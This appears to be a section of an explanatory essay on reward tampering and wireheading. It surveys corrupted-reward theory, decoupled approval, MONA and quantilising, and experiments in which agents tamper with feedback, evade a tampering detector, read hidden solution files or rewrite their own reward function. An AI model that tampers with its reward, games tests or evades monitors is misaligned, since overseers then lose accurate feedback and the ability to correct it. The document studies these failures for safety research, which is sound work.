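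Suppose the cleaning robot can move freely between an office and a cupboard. It observes a reward of 0 in the office and 1 in the cupboard. In one world these observations are accurate, and the robot should stay in the cupboard. In a second world the true reward is 1 in the office and 0 in the cupboard, but faulty wiring reverses the observations. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the cupboard, its average regret is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. The larger of these is always at least one half, which the robot can achieve by tossing a coin to decide where to stand. Staying in either place permanently risks a regret of 1.

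The proof holds for any number of states. If true rewards can only be 0 or 1, the two-place world has four possible true reward functions, and all four fit whatever the robot observes. A world with 100 places has 2¹⁰⁰, and they all fit too, because each added place gives the robot another reported reward but also another unknown true reward.

Limiting the corruption isn't enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that high rewards are common. They compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with one that maximises the expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Even under these assumptions, in some classes of worlds both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. That is 0.9 for ten such states and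 0.999 for a thousand, so in this construction regret rises slightly as the world gets larger.

The second agent's failure is more surprising. After exploring, it must choose the state whose observed reward best indicates a high true reward, but a corrupt state may have exactly that observed reward. The result requires at least two corrupt states and prior beliefs that favour one state over the others, as nearly all do.

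### Random errors are easier

Random errors harm reinforcement learning much less. Suppose a faulty program swaps rewards of 0 and 1 with probability e, whatever the agent does. A true reward of 1 then averages 1 − e and a true reward of 0 averages e, so the better action still has the higher average reward if e is below one half. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives a similar result for a training method that scores responses in groups. Reversing all the scores in a group with probability p multiplies the expected learning signal by 1 − 2p, which leaves its direction unchanged if p is below one half. With p = 0.3, the signal is 40% as strong. The paper notes that this holds for its particular corruption rule, not for faulty checkers in general.

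A designer who knows e can remove the bias by replacing each observed reward r̂ with (r̂ − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.2, an observed 1 becomes 1.33 and an observed 0 becomes −0.33. When the true reward is 1, the corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) credits the general version to Wang and colleagues, who showed that an estimate of the corruption process is enough to construct an unbiased reward.

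The theory in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) allows for an adversary who sees each correct label before deciding whether to flip it, but the learner knows an upper limit on the number of flips.

The robot in the shower breaks all of these assumptions. The report is always wrong in the same direction, the designers don't know how it is wrong, and the robot can collect any number of wrong reports by staying in the shower.

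### Reports from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reward observed there is inflated, the agent has no other report to check it against. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that also receive reports about the rewards of states they aren't in, and call this decoupled reinforcement learning.

Suppose the cleaning robot knows that at most one of its two places is corrupt, meaning that reports it receives there may be wrong. The table compares what the robot can conclude. Each pair in the last column gives the true reward of the office, then that of the cupboard.

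| Kind of feedback | Report received in the office | Report received in the cupboard | True rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Office 0 | Cupboard 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | Office 0, cupboard 1 | Office 0, cupboard 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the robot can rule out only (1, 0), because it would require both places to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, every answer except (0, 1) would require both places to be corrupt, so the robot knows that the true rewards are (0, 1).

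More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can reach any state from any other. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get a report from a state known to be safe or reports from more than 2q different states. In the second case, as with the thermometers, most of the reports must be right because at most q can be wrong. The average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward then shrinks towards zero.

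The robot needs reports on each state from more places, and a larger world may or may not provide them. In an office with 100 positions, at most three of them corrupt, the robot needs reports on each position from seven places. If the office grows to 1,000 positions with 30 corrupt ones, it needs reports from 61. It can easily get them if people anywhere in the building can tell it about any position. But if it can learn about a position only from the 20 nearest ones, it has enough reports in the small office and too few in the large one. Complexity therefore helps when it gives the robot more ways to learn about one part of the world from another.

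Learning also takes longer in larger environments. The proof bounds the expected learning time by 4D × |A|²ᴰ × |S|³ steps, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route. For a 5 by 5 grid with five actions, D is 8 and the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The bound is extremely loose because the proof assumes the agent finds its way by moving at random, but it shows that a guarantee of eventual learning may have little practical value.

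Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several ways of teaching an agent. Watching a supervisor act mostly provides information about states near the current one, so the agent may observe each state from too few others. Stories can describe any state from almost anywhere, and a person can carefully evaluate states while the agent is back in a laboratory its designers have made safe. The robot that is drawn to the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time.

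These methods share a weakness. The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, as with a local sensor fault. The assumption fails for a supervisor with a mistaken opinion about showers, who would repeat it in every room. And if the agent carries a delusion box with it, every state is corrupt and no number of views is enough. Everitt and colleagues leave this case open, citing Ring and Orseau's box as the example. They also leave open what happens if the agent receives false information about which state it is in.

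Even when the extra information is reliable, an agent may not use it well. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) adapts the mirror worlds to test language models. A model saw the reported results of a game with two options. After the fourth round, the reports might reverse, either because the options had swapped values or because the reporter had started to lie. The model saw exactly the same text in both cases. Nik Khah then added a verified record of the true payoff from one later round. The rules stated that a reporter who started lying would keep lying, so this record was enough to show which explanation was correct.

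Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the test, identified the lying reporter every time. But it also called an honest reporter a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. When the prompt stated the answer in that situation, the model was always right, so it had understood the question. Its accuracy on honest reporters also depended heavily on an irrelevant detail, whether the record concerned round five or round six. The models were older and had to answer with one letter without reasoning first, so this is weak evidence about current systems. Still, an agent with this bias would discard honest corrections along with false ones.

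### Choosing at random from the good options

If extra reports aren't available, a designer can limit the damage by making the agent optimise less thoroughly. Everitt and colleagues use a *quantilising* agent, an idea from Taylor (2016). The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose at most q of N states are corrupt. With δ = 1 − √(q/N), the agent's average regret is at most

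1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

With one corrupt state in 25 this is 0.36, and with one in 1,000 it is about 0.06. A larger world therefore offers some protection here, if it adds many states with a high true reward and few corrupt ones. The proof requires at least half the states to have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least a tenth to have one of at least 0.9, and so on. It also requires that the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues give a version for worlds where it can't, but that guarantee may be much weaker.

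An experiment tested the idea on a small grid. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The experiment compared Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with a "softmax" version that chooses more randomly and with quantilising agents at three thresholds. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time.

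| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, softmax | True reward, quantilising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

Q-learning had an average observed reward of about 0.92 in all three grids because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. When there were several goals, the quantilising agent's average true reward was about what it would get by choosing at random among the tiles that looked good. With four goals and one corrupt tile, for example, a random choice picks a goal four times out of five, for an average of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With only one goal, the agent did worse than the 0.45 expected from a random choice. Its results also varied greatly between runs, since a run that picked the corrupt tile received almost no true reward.

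Everitt and colleagues speculate that quantilising would reduce wireheading because overriding a sensor may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. That seems reasonable for a robot that has to find tape and a photograph, but less so if many different plans lead to the same corrupt state. Their general version therefore picks among plans that earn their reward in different states.

### Feedback made of blocks

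In the grid, a programmer chose the corrupt tile and the false number it produced. Kumar and colleagues wanted corruption to arise from what an agent does to the objects around it. They first generalised the theory to a *corrupt feedback process*, in which the agent can ask questions. Each step works as follows:

1. In state S, the agent takes an action and may also submit a query, K.
2. A feedback provider replies with D = δ(S, K). The agent's designer chooses the function δ, so the reply could be a reward, a demonstration or advice.
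3. The world moves to state S′, and the agent receives c(S′, K, D), which may differ from D.

The true reward serves only to evaluate the agent, which never sees it. REALab is a simulated room where the distance between two blocks stores the feedback. Nobody has to write the corruption function c, because the physics engine determines the error if the agent pushes a block after the feedback provider has positioned it.

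### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used this world in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* to test a learning method that assumes the agent can influence every feedback mechanism. The method makes two changes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

One approach is to replace rewards with approval. A supervisor rates each action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be, and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest immediate rating. The agent therefore has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, because it doesn't count later increases in its ratings. But if a block is already within reach, grabbing it raises the rating the agent receives for that same action.

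Decoupling addresses that case. The learning process has five steps:

1. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action.
2. The agent draws an action to carry out and, separately, draws an action to ask about from the same probabilities.
3. It carries out the first action, while the supervisor rates the second.
4. The rating reaches the agent through the blocks, in whatever condition the first action left them.
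5. The learning algorithm makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating received.

Suppose the supervisor rates cleaning 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and tampers half the time, its queries return an average of 1 + 5 = 6 for cleaning and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so cleaning still rates 1 higher.

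The general proof is short. Let k be the action the agent asks about, and let g(k) be the change in the policy's settings that makes k more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c) × g(k)] = E[δ(s, k) × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)].

The last term splits into two factors because the amount of corruption, c, depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of k. One factor, E[g(k)], is zero because the action probabilities must still add up to 1. The corruption therefore drops out on average, however large it is.

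This independence is easy to lose. During training, an agent whose policy favours tampering will both tamper more often and ask about tampering more often, so queries about tampering become associated with high ratings. In 100 runs of a two-action problem, a version of Q-learning with decoupled queries but no correction for this effect favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in only 15 runs. With the correction, it did so in 98.

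Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. An agent succeeded in a world if it collected at least 80% of the true reward its supervisor would have collected. The decoupled agent succeeded in every world, while an agent that used approval without decoupling succeeded in 35% of them.

### Results in the simulated room

The main experiment gave each agent a first-person view of a room containing small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor opened a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to collect the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. "Secure" in the table means the agent learned from true rewards that it couldn't alter. "Policy gradient" is a method that adjusts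 the probabilities of actions directly.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, secure | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary rewards through blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

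The ordinary agent tampered even though it had to do so by physical means, and it scored almost nothing on the real task. The secure agent gained nothing by disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often than accident would explain.

Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sighted learning, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% or 26%. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering to roughly a half or a third. On another task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering, agents with approval alone tampered in 1% of episodes, and decoupling made no clear difference.

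The detector's failure bears on the claim that somebody would notice tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, penalised the agent when the network detected it, and ended any episode in which the network was more than 50% confident. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that had trained against it learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46% of episodes.

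These experiments are now a historical baseline. Each agent needed about 100 million steps, and the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. The results show that an agent can learn from a competent supervisor through a channel the agent could corrupt. They don't show where the supervisor's knowledge would come from in a world too complicated for people to judge each action, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that rating actions nobody has carried out may be difficult.

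### When corruption reaches the queries

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They call an action *self-aggrandising* if it raises the ratings for queries about itself in particular.

In the earlier example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the query is about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, queries about tampering return 10p on average and queries about cleaning return 1. The agent learns to clean as long as p is below 0.1 and to tamper once p is above it. An agent that rarely tampers at first may therefore not learn to tamper, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a weaker guarantee might hold when self-aggrandising actions are unlikely enough. But if the agent happens to tamper often during a period of exploration, p could rise above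 0.1.

If tampering instead replaces the rating of every query with 10 for one step, the difference between cleaning and tampering shrinks from 1 to 1 − p, and the agent still learns the right thing, but more slowly. If the replacement is permanent, all later ratings are identical and the agent learns nothing more. If tampering permanently reverses every rating, the agent learns the opposite of what the supervisor wants, as in the mirror world. Decoupling separates an action from its own rating within a step, but it can't restore information that no longer reaches the agent.

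The blocks in REALab made the harmful cases unlikely. Moving a block shifts the feedback by a constant, but Kumar and colleagues note that it can't permanently raise the feedback for only particular actions. Decoupled approval is designed to withstand similar corruption, although Uesato and colleagues say that the simulated room doesn't exactly satisfy their assumption. A human supervisor's feedback can be corrupted in more ways. For example, an assistant could persuade its user that one type of recommendation is especially valuable, which would raise the ratings for only that type.

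Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" test. People should be very wary of using a method in the real world if it fails in REALab, because the real world offers many more ways to tamper. Success in REALab shows only that the method can handle movable blocks.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later developed the approval half of the method in *MONA*. They trained agents to consider only the immediate reward for each action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base that estimate on what actually happened afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its current state and reward but not later ones, so it gains nothing by preparing to tamper. In a grid where an agent could block a camera and then get credit twice, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement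 learning learned to do so, and agents trained with MONA did not. MONA also worked in two short tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one of them, ordinary training led the model to write tests that its own code could trivially pass.

MONA rewards the action that the agent takes, without a separately drawn query, so the agent can still benefit from tampering if it tampers and collects the benefit in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They also expect MONA to miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, and didn't recommend using it to train the systems of the time.

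The single-step gap matters most for agents whose actions are high-level instructions, such as "reorganise the camera system", because a single instruction could carry out all of the tampering. Uesato and colleagues give this as a reason to keep decoupling rather than rely on short-sightedness alone.

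## Whether a learning agent discovers the tampering

An agent that learns by trial and error repeats what has earned it reward before, so a way of tampering that it never tries can't affect what it learns. Many people who call the real world too complex for wireheading seem to have this in mind. A robot could do so many things in an office that it may never happen to tape a photograph over its lens.

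### How long it takes by chance

Suppose an agent chooses at random among 7 actions at each step, and one exact sequence of k actions would tamper with its reward. Each try succeeds with probability 1/7ᵏ, so the agent needs 7ᵏ tries on average.

| Exact steps needed | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 2,401 |
| 8 | 5.8 million |
| 12 | 13.8 billion |
| 20 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |

Whether a training run is long enough for an agent to discover a tampering sequence by chance depends on where the sequence can begin. In 2 million random steps, an eight-step sequence that works from anywhere has about a 29% chance of occurring. If it works only from the start of an episode, and each episode lasts 640 steps, the agent gets 3,125 tries and the chance drops to about 0.05%.

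A richer world usually offers more actions, which makes the search much longer. With 70 actions instead of 7, finding the eight-step sequence takes 100 million times as many tries. This is the strongest argument that complexity hides tampering from a learner.

But the calculation assumes that only one exact sequence works, which is rarely true. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents with seven actions in a small grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The shortest solution had a median length of 17 steps, and random play would produce a specific sequence of that length about once in 2.3 × 10¹⁴ tries. Yet agents whose behaviour stayed close to random first reached the goal after a median of 27,344 steps, because a vast number of longer routes also lead there. Many routes could likewise lead to tampering. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents that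 bypass a challenge through glitches, omissions and unintended interactions, and a complex world is likely to contain more of these.

The agent also has to discover how to do the intended task. If cleaning takes 12 exact steps and tampering takes eight, with seven possible actions at each step, random play finds the tampering 2,401 times as often as the cleaning. Complexity therefore hides tampering from an agent that learns through random play only if it makes tampering harder to find than the intended task.

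### What shortens the search

Rewards along the way shorten the search most. If the agent gets a little more reward for each correct step, it can find the first step in about seven tries, keep it, and then look for the second. Eight steps then take about 56 tries instead of 5.8 million. The office-cleaning robot's reward program happens to give rewards of this kind, because it gives more reward when fewer pieces of litter appear in the picture. A strip of tape over a quarter of the lens may hide a quarter of the litter, so the robot gets some reward for a poor attempt at covering the lens and more for a better one.

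Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as hacking in which at least two steps are needed together for the high return, and none of them is enough alone. These cases are harder to discover because an agent that finds the first step gets no sign that it is worth repeating.

Prior knowledge shortens the search by making the right actions more likely from the start. If the agent picks each correct step with probability 0.5, it completes the eight-step sequence about once in 256 tries. With probability 0.9, it does so about once in 2.3 tries. A language model has this sort of prior knowledge, since people have written a lot about fooling cameras and editing files.

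Running many copies of the robot also speeds up discovery. If a thousand copies train one shared system, one of them finds the sequence after an average of about 5,765 tries per copy, and the others then learn from it.

An agent with a model of its world can discover tampering by planning rather than by chance. If it had seven actions and simulated a million sequences per second, it could check every eight-step plan in under six seconds. Checking every 20-step plan would take about 2,500 years, but better methods don't check each plan separately. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. In a world with 10,000 states and seven actions, 20 rounds of updates take 1.4 million calculations. Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration in their grid where an agent could block a camera, so finding the exploit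 there didn't depend on chance.

Complexity also limits planning. No computer can store a table of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states of the office floor, so a planner in a realistic world has to approximate. The planner can't discover the tampering unless its model represents what tape does to a lens. Both are limits of the agent rather than the environment, so the search barrier protects against a weak learner and weakens whenever someone gives the learner better hints, more experience or a better model.

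In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty reward functions and varied the agents' model size, training time, action resolution and observation noise. More capable agents often exploited the faults more, getting a higher reward by the faulty measure and a lower one by the true measure. These rewards were badly written rather than tampered with, but a learner has to discover either kind of exploit.

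Pan and colleagues also found sudden shifts, which they call phase transitions. At certain levels of capability, the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. This could happen when a behaviour requires a long sequence of correct steps. An agent that gets each of eight steps right half the time completes all of them in 0.4% of tries. At 70% per step, it succeeds in about 6% of tries, and at 90% per step, in about 43%. Steady improvement at single steps can therefore look like the sudden appearance of a new behaviour, and a designer who had tested only the weaker agents would almost never have seen it.

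### Whether reward is the agent's goal

The calculations so far assume that an agent that discovers tampering will exploit it. In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner questioned a related assumption, arguing that reward shapes a trained agent's habits without becoming its goal. When a robot receives a reward after picking up litter, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever in the robot led to that action, such as a tendency to reach for litter when it sees some. This process doesn't require the robot to represent reward or to want it.

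Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a certain button also delivers reward. On Turner's account, it has no habit of acting for the sake of reward, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, if it can foresee that the reward would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up litter. Turner thinks this is why most people don't seek out addictive drugs they know would be intensely rewarding.

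One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people have that as their goal. Selection for reward also selects for anything that correlates with it. If the goal in every training world is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for approaching red objects.

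The mathematics of a common family of learning methods supports part of this argument. In a simple policy-gradient method, the average push towards an action k is proportional to

π(k) × (r(k) − r̄),

where π(k) is the probability that the agent takes the action, r(k) is the reward for it, and r̄ is the agent's average reward. Suppose working pays 1 and tampering pays 10. If the agent tampers half the time, the push towards tampering is 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. If it tampers once in a million times, the push is about 0.000009, or 250,000 times weaker. If it never tampers, the push is exactly zero, however large the reward would have been. But the push is positive whenever the agent does tamper, and it grows as tampering becomes more common, at least until the agent tampers most of the time.

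In *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, a reply to Turner, Gao accepts that a trained agent needn't care about reward as such. But he distinguishes the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, from the algorithm that searches for policies with high reward. The sensors, the reward program and the memory that holds the result are parts of the world, so some policies bypass the task and set the reward directly. Gao argues that the policies with the highest possible reward are of this kind, and that a powerful enough search algorithm will therefore tend to find them.

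A policy of this kind need not have reward as its goal either. Its goal could be for a particular memory register to hold a large number, or for a certain transistor to misfire. In Gao's view, whether an agent tampers depends on how powerful the learning algorithm is, how easily a policy can tamper, and which kinds of policy the algorithm favours.

A commenter on the post objected that even a strong algorithm can learn only from what the current policy has done. If a program takes one of two branches, the update contains no information about how the other would have turned out. Gao answered that this describes weak algorithms. A stronger one could use a model of the world to choose which policies to try, or could favour simple policies, and the simplest policy that fits might be the one concerned with the register. The commenter doubted that simplicity arguments can predict what neural networks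 learn.

Gao also gives the example of the human brain, whose reward system is fairly crude and so doesn't steer people towards having electrodes implanted. Once the electrodes are in, however, the reward system quickly rewires the rest of the brain to want them. Addiction works similarly when somebody doesn't foresee the effect of a first dose. Turner allows for this, and recommends keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

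The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Turner's argument concerns what a particular learner comes to want from its own experience, while Gao's concerns which policies exist and what an ideal search would select. Neither argument gives the probability that a particular robot in a real office will tamper. Turner's argument from habits also applies less well to agents that explicitly plan for reward, such as the idealised ones that Ring and Orseau studied. He mainly had in mind methods that adjust a policy without planning, and *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. However, a commenter on Gao's post pointed out that some planning agents have no incentive to tamper, because their designers define the reward in terms of the agent's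 model. Hibbard's proposal to value the floor instead of the picture is one example.

Turner has since changed part of the argument. The 2022 version relied on agents forming other goals before they had any concept of reward, but a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so Turner now considers reward-seeking agents more likely. The follow-up essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, still maintains that the reward hacking observed so far consists almost entirely of finding unintended solutions to tasks rather than seeking reward for its own sake. One commenter agreed that OpenAI's o3 model probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thought that models determined to "solve the task" by any means could be unsafe for similar reasons.

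### When tampering takes one step

Researchers who want to study tampering usually make it easy to find. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a collection of small test worlds from 2017, includes a garden where an agent gets reward for tomatoes that look watered. The agent can make all of them look watered by stepping onto a square with a bucket, even as the plants dry out. Metoyer describes later work by Çağatan and Zhao (2026), who gave language models text versions of these gridworlds. Reinforcement learning locked the models into strategies with locally high reward before they had discovered safer ones. Encouraging the models to act more randomly didn't solve this, because a little encouragement had no effect and a lot made training unstable.

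Metoyer's own experiments tested whether an agent would abandon a task for tampering even when the task was worth more reward. The grid with the key and the door comes from MiniGrid, a standard set of small test worlds. Besides a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, the agent had three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew over time and fell when the agent satisfied it. Let D be the sum of the squares of the three needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent received an extra reward equal to the drop in D.

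These extra rewards have a ceiling. Over an episode of T steps they add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

All the terms in between cancel, and D can't be negative, so the total is at most 0.75 whatever the agent does.

In some runs, Metoyer tested tampering with the input to the reward function by turning one of the seven actions, which normally does nothing, into a reset that set every need to zero. The reset had no penalty, was always available and took one step, so an agent acting at random would find it almost at once. But an agent that only tampered could get no more than 0.75, while the best plans that reached the goal scored at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. An ideal agent would therefore follow those plans, using the reset once or twice and then going to the goal.

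The trained agents did not discover the tampering. Without the reset, 71 of 80 runs learned the task, succeeding in at least 90% of episodes by the end of training, compared with 2 of 80 with the reset. In a second MiniGrid task with a locked door, the reset reduced the number from 20 of 20 to none.

The trained agents' choice of actions stayed close to random overall, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they had become addicted to the reset. An agent that acts at random presses each button on about 14% of steps. In the four versions of the experiment, the trained agents pressed the reset on a median of 6%, 10%, 19% and 27% of steps. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer prefers to say that the agents failed to learn the task.

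One possible explanation is that almost any behaviour satisfied the needs. An agent pressing at random would hit the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps the needs low and collects most of the 0.75 available. The trained agents, which were still nearly random, collected 93% to 96% of that maximum. The frequent small rewards from pressing may then have obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer proposes this explanation but didn't test it. The logs are consistent with it: nearly all the agents had reached the goal at some point, and most of those that later failed had never learned to reach it reliably.

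The reset therefore made the honest task harder to discover. Agents with the extra rewards learned the task in all 20 runs without the reset, but in only 1 of 20 with it. Agents that received only the reward for the goal learned it in 11 of 20 runs.

Charging the agent for each press changed the outcome:

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
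| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had expected only about 3 of 20 runs to succeed with a penalty of 0.1 per press. The penalty may have worked so well because an agent that pressed 91 times per episode would lose 9.1, about twelve times the most it could gain from its needs. Seven of the 20 agents trained with this penalty still pressed at least once per episode on average, but they learned the task anyway.

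This result suggests another way for a realistic world to discourage tampering. A robot that tapes its lens spends time and energy doing so, and a small penalty like that might be enough to keep it working. But the benefit of tampering in these experiments was at most 0.75. A penalty of 0.1 would make no difference in the *AIXIjs* grid, where tampering makes every later reward read as about 10¹⁶.

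In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether an automated search could find a more robust reward. Two search methods each tried 120 combinations of artificial needs and kept those that best helped agents learn two MiniGrid tasks. The reset wasn't available during the search. Metoyer then trained new agents on the key-and-door task with the reward one of the methods chose. All 20 runs without the reset learned the task, but only 4 of 20 with it did. By the end, the agents again pressed the reset less often than chance, on 7.9% of steps, so this too was mainly a failure to learn.

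The search couldn't have selected for resistance to the reset, because none of the candidate rewards were tested against it. A designer who tests rewards in a simplified world has the same problem, since a reward can perform well there and fail in the real world if the real world has one easy way to tamper that the simplified world lacked.

### Changing the world and keeping the agent

A direct test of the objection from complexity would keep the learner and the tampering action the same while adding rooms, objects and interactions around them. Metoyer's experiments used two different tasks with the same learning method, but the reset was one press away in both. Pan and colleagues mostly varied the agents. Together, these studies show that easy exploits can ruin learning in small worlds and that better learners exploit faults more, but they don't measure how well a complicated world hides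 an exploit.

A side result in *Satisfied, Not Solving* shows that the environment can affect whether an agent ends up reward hacking. Even without the reset, an agent could "farm" its needs by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. This is ordinary reward hacking, and it yielded less reward than doing the task. When the needs grew by 1/40 per step, 9 of 20 agents in the key-and-door task ended up farming. None did in the other task, where agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training but nearly all later stopped.

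Agents learned that second task quickly, which may have kept farming from becoming established. But another of Metoyer's experiments casts doubt on whether quick learning alone explains the difference. Agents in that experiment started in the room with the goal early in training, so that they found it sooner, and 10 of 20 still ended up farming. The two tasks also counted somewhat different events as satisfying a need, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world.

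Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied task difficulty more systematically, using five language models that had finished training. The models played three puzzles with access to a simulated file system, where the researchers had planted a bug in the game's code and a hidden file containing the solution. Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty. At each higher level, Wordle, a word-guessing game, allowed fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi had more disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle started more thoroughly shuffled. Every model played ten games of each puzzle at each level.

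For most models and puzzles, cheating became more common as the puzzle got harder. A larger problem needn't protect against a shortcut. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 3ⁿ arrangements and takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to solve, so going from three disks to seven raises the minimum from 7 moves to 127, but the file with the solution can stay just as easy to reach. The rise in cheating agrees with the earlier calculations for ideal agents, where a lower return from honest work made tampering attractive at a lower level of confidence.

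The evidence is limited because ten games per combination is a small sample and reading a solution file is a shortcut rather than tampering with the reward. Allowing fewer guesses also makes Wordle harder without making the environment more complex.

Roth and colleagues also had three of the models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models often won and lost several games before they first used the hidden solution, and after that they almost always used it again. Nobody retrained them between games, so they learned to do this only from their memory of the session. A one-game test would have missed much of this learning.

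## Tampering by language-model agents in real software

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools for running commands and editing files. If it can read the code that scores it, it can reason about what would get a high score, so it relies much less on chance to find a way to tamper than the learners in small grid worlds do.

The environments also differ. One programmer can know every rule of a grid world, but a test for a coding agent typically runs on an operating system, a network, a package installer and a testing tool. Different people wrote these for different purposes, and nobody has examined every way they interact.

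*BenchShield* (2026), a proposal for monitoring such tests, describes two flaws that arose this way. In one task, the settings of a trusted proof checker were part of the package that the agent submitted, so the agent could change them. In another, the agent could reach the correct answers over the network, and the scoring procedure examined only the final submission. *BenchShield* compares such flaws to software vulnerabilities, which an attacker can combine. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. Ten flaws form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, though most pairs are presumably useless to an attacker.

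Only the first flaw lets an agent tamper with the process that produces the reward. An agent that copies the answers does not change that process. Most studies of language-model agents count both as "reward hacking" or "cheating", so their totals are higher than the number of tampering cases.

### Learning to cheat during training

Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. They then tested the models in settings that the training had never covered, where a model could rewrite its own reward function. Some models did so, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, reports a rate below 1%. Training the models not to game the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless.

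A rate below 1% could still matter if training continued. At 0.1%, for example, tampering would be rewarded in about ten of every 10,000 episodes, and each reward would make the behaviour slightly more likely. But according to the review, the sequence of tasks was artificial and may not arise in ordinary training. The experiment shows that a habit of exploiting simple flaws can extend to the reward function. It provides little evidence about whether complexity prevents tampering, because the researchers had put the reward code within the model's reach and knew where to look for changes.

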